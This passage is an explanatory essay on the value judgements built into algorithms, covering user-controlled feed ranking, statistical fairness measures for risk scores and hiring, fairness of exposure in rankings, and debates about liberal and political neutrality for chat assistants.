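Suppose a woman gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.5 and wealth −0.5. A post that scores 6 for caring and 4 for wealth gets a total of 4, and so does one that scores 3 for caring and 2 for tradition. The program breaks the tie by keeping the two posts in X's original order, so the order she sees depends on X's ranking as well as her values. If she leaves every slider at zero, all the posts tie and she sees them in X's order.

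In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side and had to say which one reflected a value they had rated highly. They were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their own feed in 73 per cent of trials after moving one slider and in about 62 per cent after moving more than one. These results show that people can often see the effect of their choices, but not that they would be happier with the new feed after a month.

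For people who could move all nineteen sliders, the researchers also compared X's ordering with the one produced by the users' values. The average correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, so the two orderings were almost unrelated. X's feeds were strongest in pleasure and novelty and much weaker in values such as caring and equality.

User control answers part of the question of which values to use. If a man wants fewer posts about wealth and more about nature, probably no one has a better claim to decide. The aim of the feed doesn't determine how much weight each should get, so his settings do, much as a searcher's purpose can determine which results are relevant.

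But as with a search engine that lets people set a weight, other people still decide much of the outcome, including the definitions that the language model applies and the default settings. Both tools also only reorder posts that X's algorithm has already selected, so a user can't promote a post that X never sent him. If people use the sliders to hide everything that challenges their values, public debate may suffer. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* proposes limiting how far anyone can depart from the population's overall settings, but somebody would have to set that limit, and the population's settings would become another baseline.

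Users' preferences also depend partly on what they have already seen. In the X experiment, people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm gave more weight to the issues that Republicans stress. If they had then set sliders for their feeds, their choices might have reflected the algorithm they were trying to replace. A platform would still have good reason to respect those choices as the users' own, but it couldn't treat them as a neutral baseline.

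## Fairness in risk scores, hiring and ranking

A defendant can't adjust or opt out of the risk score that a court consults when deciding whether to detain her before trial, whereas a user who dislikes her feed can change its settings or leave the platform. The defendant has to live with the choices of the people who built the scoring program. Phillips-Brown argues that the program's aim leaves many of those choices open, just as the aim of relevance does in search.

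Hiring programs have the same problem as search engines, because qualification has several dimensions. Phillips-Brown compares it to skill at basketball. Jack dribbles better than Nashid and Nashid shoots better than Jack, and the idea of basketball skill doesn't determine how much each ability counts. A program can learn only from what an employer has recorded about past staff, such as their sales or how long they stayed, so she must also choose which measure to use. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, give the example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. It could define success by grades, by salary after graduation or by the respect of fellow students. The year in which it measures grades also matters. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a university that admits people on their predicted first-year grades will turn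 away more of them than one that uses second-year grades.

Other programs sort people into categories, and somebody has to decide where each category begins. Phillips-Brown imagines one that rates children in foster care as at low, medium or high risk of abuse if they return to their families. (Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses similar software.) That aim doesn't determine whether "high" begins at 10, 20, 21 or 50 per cent. An agency could choose the threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error would be, as Rudner's scientists do. If it thinks that sending a child back to abuse is four times as bad as keeping a safe child in care, "high" should begin at 20 per cent. If it thinks nine times as bad, "high" should begin at 10 per cent. Even if the agency knew every child's exact risk, it couldn't work out from that which of these judgements is right.

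A program can also have two aims that conflict. American courts are supposed to base detention before trial on whether the defendant will commit a crime and whether she will fail to appear in court. Suppose a program combines these two risks into one score. One defendant has a 30 per cent chance of committing a crime and a 10 per cent chance of missing her hearing, and another has chances of 25 and 20 per cent. If the risks count equally, the second defendant scores higher, by 22.5 to 20. If the risk of crime gets four-fifths of the weight, the first scores higher, by 26 to 24.

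A search engine must put some page first, but the designers of these two programs could leave the value judgement to a caseworker or judge, who would be accountable for it. The foster-care program could report a risk of 17 per cent instead of "medium", and the court's program could report two numbers instead of one. Richard Jeffrey's advice to scientists, to report only probabilities, is quite practical here.

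Johnson considers this reply in connection with COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to score defendants. Its maker's guide describes five steps, from assessment to evaluation, with the program used only in the first. Johnson answers that risk scores sway judges, whatever the guide recommends. That is a good reason to study how judges read a number, but not to prefer the word "high", which hides a threshold that the judge didn't choose.

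### Leaving out race and sex

The makers of such programs often promise that the programs don't use race or sex. COMPAS, for example, does not ask about race. In Phillips-Brown's terms, this amounts to a promise of local neutrality about social categories, which rules out egalitarian values as well as racist ones.

Racist values can shape a program's results even when race has been deleted from its data. A lender who wants to keep out Black borrowers can use ZIP codes instead, which overlap heavily with race because American housing is segregated.

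An engineer can also include group membership in a program without favouring or disfavouring the group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, mentions early findings about a tool that US federal courts use to plan supervision after conviction. A given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending across races, but not across sexes. Such a score overstates the risk of one sex and understates the risk of the other. An engineer who adds sex to the program only to correct this error is pursuing the program's aim.

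A program can be locally neutral and still treat people unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an employer who wants reliable staff and judges applicants by references from their previous employers. If those employers marked women down for absences that they overlooked in men, the women will score lower, although the program has no data on anyone's sex and the new employer has no view about it. The hospitals that used cost in place of need made a similar mistake. Phillips-Brown adds that the weights given to different aspects of qualification may accidentally disadvantage a group, whose members then have the same complaint as his P Party, that the employer could just as well have chosen other weights.

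Banning proxies for race and sex as well would require agreeing on what a proxy is. On one account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a trait is a proxy for sex if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with sex. Having attended a women's college might be such a proxy when a program predicts who will succeed as a software engineer. But a ZIP code would not be a proxy for race in lending, since it also gives some information about income. On a historical account, whether a trait is a proxy depends on why the correlation exists, and ZIP codes count because housing discrimination helped to produce it. This account is closer to what people object to, but it also makes many useful predictors suspect, because past injustice has affected income and schooling too.

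### When measures of fairness conflict

One can look at a program's results if inspecting its inputs doesn't show whether it is fair. ProPublica, a news organisation, did this in 2016 for the risk-scoring program COMPAS, using scores from Broward County, Florida. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both descriptions of the data were accurate.

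An invented example shows how this can happen. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group one and 20 in group two will reoffend. A program rates everyone "high" or "low". In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it rates high reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those it rates low.

| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 80, of whom 48 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
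| Rated low | 20, of whom 2 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who would not reoffend | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Missed, among reoffenders | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, which is roughly what statisticians call calibration. But an innocent member of group one is more than six times as likely as an innocent member of group two to get a high rating.

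Chouldechova proved that something like this has to happen. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of people rated high who reoffend, m the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Then

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For group one this gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.96 = 0.64, and for group two 0.25 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.10. If v and m were the same in both groups, f would still be four times as high in group one, because p/(1 − p) is four times as high there. In the Broward County data on 6,150 Black and white defendants, 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. Critics said that ProPublica had set its threshold for "high risk" too low, but the gap in errors remained when Chouldechova used a higher one.

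Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that run from 0 to 1. They considered three conditions: that scores are calibrated within each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that everyone else does too. A short calculation shows why the three conflict. Call the two averages x for reoffenders and y for everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its share of reoffenders, so px + (1 − p)y = p. This rearranges to

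y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means the groups must reoffend at the same rate. The only exception is when x is 1 and y is 0, meaning that the program predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the groups reoffend at nearly the same rate or the program predicts almost perfectly. Their theorem applies to human judges as well.

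To equalise the rates of wrongful flags, a court would have to depart from the program's ratings. It could raise group two's rate of wrongful flags to 64 per cent by flagging 48 more people rated low, about 43 of whom would not have reoffended. Or it could lower group one's rate to 10 per cent by flagging only about one in six of the people rated high, chosen by lot, but it would then miss 85 per cent of the group's reoffenders. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* notes that equalising even one error rate across groups essentially requires randomising calibrated predictions, and calls this "intuitively disturbing". More accurate predictions would help both groups and reduce the conflict.

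### Whether the measure belongs to the aim

If the program's aim is to estimate each defendant's risk, calibration seems to be part of that aim. If a program gives people in one group a 60 per cent risk and the predicted outcome occurs for only 45 per cent of them, its estimate is wrong for that group. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, shows that in many settings a program trained only for accuracy will be calibrated within groups. It also shows that the closer a score comes to the best possible one, the more it violates equality of error rates. By this reasoning, equal error rates are a value from outside the program's aim, and a designer who insists on them will often have to override accuracy.

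But courts don't exist to make predictions. If their aim is to detain people only when detention is justified, that aim plausibly includes some concern for whom the mistakes affect. Johnson sees the dispute over COMPAS as another case of the argument that choosing between errors requires judging how harmful each one is. People who want fewer false alarms about Black defendants think those mistakes are especially harmful, while defenders of the program say judges would be more biased without it. Both sides rely on moral claims, and the aim-based definition can't be used to choose between them until somebody says what the program is for. A company that calls its program a mere predictor has chosen a description that makes its preferred measure look neutral.

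A very crude program can also be perfectly calibrated. It could give everyone in group one a score of 50 per cent and everyone in group two a score of 20 per cent, provided those were the groups' actual rates. A court that detained everyone scoring above 40 per cent would then lock up all of group one and nobody from group two.

### Coins and rooms

Some philosophers think that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness, which would make the theorems less troubling. Brian Hedden argues for this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using a thought experiment. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads each label, reports it as that person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent.

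In room A, twelve people have coins with a 75 per cent chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5 per cent chance. In room B, ten people have 60 per cent coins and ten have 40 per cent coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads and ten get tails. The program wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten people who get tails in room A, and for four of the ten in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for one of the ten people who get heads in room A, and for four of the ten in room B.

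The program does not seem unfair to anyone for being in room B, where the coins are just harder to predict. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical measures that Hedden collects, including equal error rates. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which he suggests may be a genuine requirement of fairness. He ranks this above ignoring group membership. For example, if the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that coins in room A had a 10 per cent chance of heads and coins in room B a 30 per cent chance, scores would have to be based on the room to be calibrated.

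The example shows that unequal error rates aren't always unfair. It doesn't settle whether they are unfair in courts, where defendants don't come with labels stating their risk. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most systems now in use, which infer what one person will do from data about other people. Designers choose those data, and may have much better data about some groups than others, so unequal errors can be a sign of carelessness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Hellman similarly treats one measure of unequal errors as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as unfairness itself.

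Even calibration has critics. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everybody belongs to many groups. Take the 80 people in group one whom the program rates high. Perhaps half are under 25, and 30 of those 40 reoffend, while only 18 of the 40 older people do. The rating is right for the group as a whole, at 60 per cent, but the risk is 75 per cent for the younger people and 45 per cent for the older ones. A man of fifty could fairly ask why the program's accuracy about his race should reassure him. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, so somebody has to decide which groups matter. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues instead that people don't regard every lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias and have no reason to treat algorithms differently.

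The most useful part of Hedden's argument seems to be his distinction between the fairness of a prediction and the fairness of what people do with it. Someone jailed because of a false alarm has a serious complaint, while someone offered job training because of the same error may have none. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and says that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. A court can act on this without retraining the algorithm, for instance by sending reminders to defendants who might miss a hearing instead of detaining them.

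### Equally accurate models

A designer can often treat a group better without giving up accuracy, because many models predict equally well. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for work, and half of each group would do it well. An employer trains two models, and each recommends 100 people.

| | Model A, men | Model A, women | Model B, men | Model B, women |
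|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Recommended and would do well | 45 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Would do well but missed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, and each recommends 80 people who would do well. Among the applicants who would do well, model A rejects three times as many women as men, while model B rejects equal numbers. If the employer cares only about accuracy, she has no reason to prefer either model. If she chooses B because it treats women better, she is considering equal treatment in addition to accuracy, without giving up any accuracy.

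An engineer who trains two networks from different random starting points and installs the first, as in the earlier example of picking, may be making this choice without knowing it. She put no value about sex into the program, so it could well be locally neutral, but she could have run one more test to see how each network treated women.

Research on ranking and health care offers some evidence that results can be made fairer without losing quality. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a case in which using a sensitive feature, such as sex, during training improved both relevance and the distribution of exposure. It also reports that adjusting a model during training usually reduces accuracy less than correcting its output afterwards. Researchers could also improve both the fairness and the quality of the health scores trained on cost by dropping some predictors.

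The result by Liu and colleagues limits what searching through models can achieve. The employer's example was easy because equal shares of men and women would do the job well. When the outcome is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can satisfy all the conditions in Chouldechova's theorem, and the closer models get to the best possible accuracy, the harder it is to equalize their error rates across groups.

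It is also hard to measure whether two models are equally accurate. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy will typically vary by about three percentage points from one sample of 200 people to the next. An employer who has tested two models on 200 people often can't tell whether they are equally accurate or whether choosing one would sacrifice a little accuracy. She can reduce the doubt by testing on more people, but she still has to decide how small a loss to ignore.

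Under the US Civil Rights Act, an employer whose hiring test screens out a disproportionate number of women must show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer can still lose by refusing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a method that would meet the same need with less effect on women. Because an employer can be liable without intending harm, the law requires more than local neutrality. Model multiplicity makes the rule on alternatives more important, since a company that can train hundreds of models cheaply will struggle to argue that it had no alternative. Some legal scholars argue that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

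Some men miss out on a recommendation by accident if model B is chosen over model A, just as some women would if model A were chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Kathleen Creel and Hellman that such arbitrariness is not in itself a moral problem, but becomes one when it excludes the same person everywhere. If every employer in a city buys model B, the same men will be rejected by all of them. A mixture of equally good models would spread the rejections among more people.

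### Breaking ties and overriding qualification

Choosing between models can affect hundreds of applicants, but an employer can also choose between just two applicants on grounds of social justice. Phillips-Brown takes the term "positive action" from British law for cases in which an employer favours a black applicant over an equally qualified white one because of race. In these cases, social justice supplements qualification. If the employer ranks the black applicant above a better-qualified white one, social justice overrides qualification.

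Using race to break a tie gives the rejected applicant a different complaint from using it to override a difference in merit. An applicant who loses a tie can object that the employer considered race, but he was not the better candidate and would have had no stronger claim to the job under a coin toss. If the employer passes him over for a weaker candidate, he can also object that he was better. His complaint may still be outweighed, and its strength depends on the gap between the candidates. If an employer replaces ten applicants who each have a 60 per cent chance of doing well with ten who each have a 50 per cent chance, she should expect to have one fewer good worker. If the chances were 90 and 30 per cent, she should expect six fewer.

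Positive action would seldom apply if it covered only exact ties, because two applicants are rarely equal in every respect. Far more often, one writes better and the other manages people better, and neither is more qualified overall. If positive action is fair between equals, it seems fair here too, since the white applicant isn't more qualified in either case. But allowing it in these cases makes abuse easier, because an employer can always claim that neither applicant in a close contest is better overall. She could guard against this by writing down an acceptable range of weights for each skill before she sees the applicants, and making that claim only if their ranking changes within that range.

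### Six candidates

Ranking adds another difficulty because it can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in attention. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a website that shows employers six software engineers, three men and three women. A score of 0.80 means 80 per cent of employers would find the candidate relevant. The men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the women score 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77.

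Employers pay less attention to candidates further down the list. A common formula sets the exposure of each position at

1/log₂(1 + rank)

so first place gets 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and sixth 0.36. If the site sorts by score, the men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. The women have 96 per cent of the men's relevance and about 55 per cent of their exposure.

The site could divide attention among candidates differently. The last column shows the resulting fall in the list's total value to employers, which is the sum of each candidate's score multiplied by her exposure.

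| Rule | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | Cost to employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by score | 0.71 | 0.39 | None |
| Alternate men and women, with a man first | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.16% |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.39% |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.42% |

No single list can satisfy the last two rules exactly, so the site has to show different employers different lists. Alternating men and women, with a coin toss to decide who goes first, equalises exposure with the least loss of usefulness to employers. Singh and Joachims find such mixtures of lists with a standard optimisation method that works for much longer lists. They also consider a rule about clicks, since candidates benefit from an employer's interest rather than a glance.

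Employers lose little value under these rules here because the candidates' scores are so similar. If the women instead scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would lead to the same alternating lists, and employers would lose about 21 per cent of the value. No order of the six could satisfy strict proportionality, which would give the women about 2 per cent of the men's exposure, because even the bottom three places get 55 per cent of what the top three get. *Fairness in Ranking* describes a later method by the same researchers that avoids this problem. For two groups, it requires only that the more relevant group get no more exposure for each point of relevance than the less relevant one, and sorting by score already meets that condition here.

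Singh and Joachims question whether putting a woman who scores 0.79 above a man who scores 0.80 overrides relevance. They return to Adam Raff's demand that search results be "based solely on relevance". Engineers usually take that to mean sorting by the probability of relevance, which serves the searcher best, but a site that gave each candidate exposure in exact proportion to her score would also be using only relevance. This is a good objection to treating the sorted list as the only neutral one. Still, if the aim is to help employers find people, the sorted list does it better, and proportional exposure overrides that aim, though it makes the ranking less than half a per cent less useful to them. If the site also exists to help engineers find work, its aim doesn't determine which rule to use.

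The scores may also understate the women's qualifications. Singh and Joachims mention that the women's whole disadvantage of 0.03 could come from 3 per cent of employers being biased against women. In that case the women are as well qualified as the men, and raising them in the list overrides those employers' preferences without favouring less qualified candidates.

Sharing exposure between two groups can leave individuals badly off. When the site sorts by score, the first man gets twice the exposure of the third, though his score is only 0.02 higher. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that their rules for groups can leave inequalities like this in place. Treating each person as a group of one would remove them, and the site would not have to choose whether to group people by sex, age or nationality. The formula also gives only an estimate of exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete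 Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that stand out visually draw more attention than their position predicts, so a striking photograph could make the site's estimate wrong.

The rules that use lotteries equalise exposure only on average. Singh and Joachims suggest tying each employer's list to the employer's identity, so that repeating a search gives the same order. A candidate whose speciality only two or three employers want could therefore be near the bottom of every list that matters to her.

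## Neutrality between people who disagree

A hiring site has to divide attention among candidates, and the people affected will disagree about which division is fair. Phillips-Brown thinks somebody should choose a rule and defend it. But if reasonable people disagree about the values behind the rule, perhaps nobody with much power should choose between those values on everyone's behalf, even if they would choose well. This is the best argument for neutrality, and it rests on respect for the people who have to live with the results. Political philosophers have long made the same argument about states.

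### Rawls and Raz

John Rawls gave the best-known modern version of the argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that people in a free society who reason carefully will still arrive at different religions and philosophies, because the evidence on such questions is hard to weigh and people's experiences differ. He called these outlooks comprehensive doctrines. Because the state can force people to obey, Rawls held that its basic laws need a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their doctrine. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* quotes his suggestion that neutrality may mean the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. A state can meet this standard while requiring schools to teach reading, but not while requiring them to teach Catholicism as the truth. The standard applies to the state's intentions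 rather than the effects of its laws, since Rawls thought it impractical to make laws affect every way of life equally.

Liberal neutrality in this sense excludes fewer values than Phillips-Brown's condition, which excludes every value outside a system's aim. Rawls openly relied on values such as fairness and toleration, and wanted to exclude only those that reasonable citizens dispute. A search engine that blocks child abuse material fails Phillips-Brown's condition, but it doesn't take sides between reasonable doctrines, since the material isn't acceptable under any of them. An engine could also use loading speed to order pages when relevance doesn't settle their order. The impossibility argument therefore doesn't refute liberal neutrality, because it shows at most that a system must rely on some outside value, and an undisputed one may be available.

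Joseph Raz rejected liberal neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He valued autonomy highly, but thought it worth having only when people use it to pursue something good. He concluded that a government that cares about autonomy should help provide worthwhile options, and needn't be neutral between these and worthless ones. Many cities subsidise libraries but not slot machines, for example, and it is hard to see whom this wrongs. Rawls could agree about libraries, because he applied his strictest requirements only to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. But this reply defends neutrality only on those questions, and most of what a search engine or a chat assistant does is more like running a library than settling them.

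Raz also observed that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A country that sells 60 rifles to one side in a war and 40 to the other isn't neutral, but it is closer to neutral than one that sells 90 and 10.

### From states to companies

Few people think a newspaper wrongs its readers by endorsing a candidate. Readers can buy another paper, and the editor can't fine or imprison them. An AI company can't punish its users this way either, so Rawls's argument doesn't apply to it directly. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* assumes, without much argument, that the principles behind state neutrality apply to private developers too, though it mentions that companies have free speech rights and that people may prefer assistants with opinions.

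A better reason to extend the argument is the influence some companies have. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which talking to a language model changed people's political attitudes, even when nobody intended to persuade them. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics, but someone who asks an assistant to explain a tax proposal may not know that the answer leans one way. If the leading assistants all lean the same way, she can't correct for it by asking another.

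The argument therefore applies to a company to the extent that it has this kind of influence. A small company that openly offers a socialist or a Catholic assistant wrongs nobody, just as one of forty small search engines may openly favour its own products. A company that answers a large share of a country's political questions has a good reason not to promote a disputed cause without disclosing it. This doesn't mean the state should enforce such restraint, because a law defining which political answers are neutral would make officials the judges of political speech, which liberal neutrality was partly meant to prevent.

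### Calling an algorithm biased

In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) apply the liberal argument to people who criticise algorithms. When a regulator, an ethics committee or a campaigner calls an algorithm biased, they are usually demanding that somebody fix it, compensate people or stop using it. The three philosophers argue that anyone exercising power or pressure may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are imposing their will on their moral equals. This requirement doesn't apply to philosophical discussion, or to a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release.

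They set a strict standard for reasonable disagreement. The two sides must have equally good evidence and adequate moral motives, and must still disagree after reasoning flawlessly. They think some vaccine mandates would pass, because even libertarians have to accept limits on endangering other people.

The main example is an algorithm that detects serious eye disease in diabetics. Trained graders catch 90 per cent of the cases that need a specialist. The algorithm catches 97 per cent among members of an ethnic group, M, and 100 per cent among everyone else. If each group has 1,000 such patients at screening, referrals rise from 900 to 970 in M and from 900 to 1,000 outside it. Both groups do better, but M now has 30 fewer referrals. An egalitarian objects to this gap, while someone who thinks that justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone does not. Public bodies should therefore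 not call this algorithm biased. If it caught only 89 per cent of cases in M, it would fall below the normal standard of care, and using it on that group would be objectionable under every reasonable theory of justice.

They conclude that an algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

1. It is less accurate for that group than for others.
2. Its use violates distributive justice, even by the most permissive reasonable standard.
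3. No one can reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities.

The third condition protects a clinic that uses the algorithm in an unjust society. Suppose members of M seldom attend screening because discrimination has pushed them into insecure jobs and they can't take the time off. Using the algorithm then lowers their share of referrals from 7.3 to 7.1 per cent. One can reasonably hold that the clinic isn't responsible for fixing the labour market.

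Muralidharan and colleagues accept that, under their requirement, the least demanding reasonable theory wins every such dispute. This is hardly neutral in its effects, since it favours whoever wants to leave the algorithm alone. They could answer that making a demand on someone needs a justification and declining to make one doesn't. But a bank that turns down a loan also exercises power over the applicant. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, starts from the same liberal ideal but puts the burden on those who make decisions by algorithm, who must justify the results to the people affected. The two duties are compatible. A bank may owe rejected applicants an explanation, and their advocates may owe the bank an argument that it could accept. Considering only one of these duties makes public justification seem to favour one side much more than it does.

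Somebody also has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. Muralidharan and colleagues exclude libertarians who see nothing wrong when a lender rejects a black applicant and accepts a white one with the same risk profile. Most people would exclude them too, on the grounds that such discrimination disrespects or harms people. But that is itself a moral claim.

### Eight approximations

Neutrality is harder for chat assistants than for loan algorithms, because people ask assistants outright whether abortion should be legal or the rich should pay more tax. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, and say no assistant can achieve it. They argue that neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility, that the middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and that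 saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can check whether a system is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. They also argue that training data and the people who rate answers are biased, and that because models respond partly at random, one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

These reasons support a weaker claim than the one in the title. Rawls accepted that neutrality rests on values. The point about moderates counts against an assistant that recommends moderate policies, but not against one that explains both sides. An assistant that won't recommend a candidate may help the front-runner without anyone intending it. Neutrality may also exist even if nobody can verify it. Fisher and colleagues concede that people may be able to justify political principles neutrally, which is close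 to what Rawls wanted, if they accept that this neutrality depends on values such as tolerance.

Phillips-Brown's argument gives a better reason. A balanced answer about abortion, like a direct answer about hurricanes, has to put something first, and it has room for only a few of the hundreds of arguments each side has made.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, at the level of a single answer, a whole system or the market. They score each for utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what she can find out.

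| Level | Approximation | What happens | What it sacrifices, by their scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Utility, agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | It offers related facts instead of an answer | Clarity, agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels it as biased | Safety, fairness |
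| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | Agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | Its maker publishes its leanings, perhaps on a "nutrition label" | Safety, fairness |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Many assistants with different leanings compete | Safety, clarity |

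An assistant can take a side even by avoiding a question. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may think it is endorsing that figure.

Approximating something requires a way to tell what counts as closer to it. This was easy in the rifle example because the country sold only one thing. But if one country sells rifles evenly and grain to only one side, and another does the reverse, the idea of neutrality doesn't determine which is more neutral. The eight approximations have the same problem, because there is no single scale on which they all come near to neutrality. The better an assistant mirrors each user, the less uniform its answers are, and an assistant that refuses to answer does the opposite of one that presents every view.

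Their scoring suggests that some of the eight approximations serve values other than neutrality. They define fairness as impartial treatment of all viewpoints, which is almost exactly how they define neutrality, and three of the approximations fail on fairness. An assistant that argues for one party and admits it is honest and lets its user discount what it tells her, which is good but doesn't make the answer more neutral. Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees fits reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality much better. An assistant that presents three of four reasonable views is closer to neutral than one that presents two, and an assistant that will joke about either party's candidate is closer than one that will joke about only one.

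Fisher and colleagues also tested four models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3 per cent of the time. They wanted direct answers to 48 other questions, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and GPT-4o answered these directly 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude presented several views on 68.8 per cent of them and avoided another 16.7 per cent. GPT-4o did best overall, but it also classified the answers, including its own. People who checked a small sample agreed with its classifications only 75 per cent of the time.

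The researchers took a side when they counted Claude's even-handedness about human rights as a fault. Blaming them for this would be odd, since few people want an assistant to be neutral about slavery.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues draw on research about mediation to argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides in a conflict. They don't think every assistant has to be neutral, but they would rather have some that everyone trusts than a separate one for each camp. This makes them sceptical of the market solution that Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity.

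They also reject defining a neutral assistant as one that never changes anyone's political views. Such an assistant would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

Their own definition works as follows. Take a question on which two groups disagree, and let s₁ and s₂ be the groups' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. First discard any answer that another beats, as in Pareto optimisation. From the rest, choose the answer with the smallest value of

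|s₁ − s₂|

This is the answer with *maximum equal approval*. Without the first step, an answer that both groups hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues picked 20 disputed American policy issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and found a standard survey question that divides people on each issue. They also collected ten questions per issue, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts. Five models answered all 200 in their usual way: Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT 5.4. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

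This produced 1,600 answers. The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer they read, such as "I approve of this AI response", giving 208,152 ratings in total. In the table, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the approval statement, and 0.75 means agreeing with it.

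| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
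| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 per cent on average. Each side preferred answers that argued its own case, but by less than 10 per cent. When participants rated fairness instead, this gap was at most about 2 per cent. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

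Grok's results show why the definition needs its first step. The two sides approved of its answers almost equally, but both approved of the balanced answers more. Grok's leanings on individual issues also cancel out in its average. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other four models' default answers leaned liberal on average, though most of the defaults leaned conservative on school vouchers and on protecting hate speech. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so today's assistants may not have these leanings.

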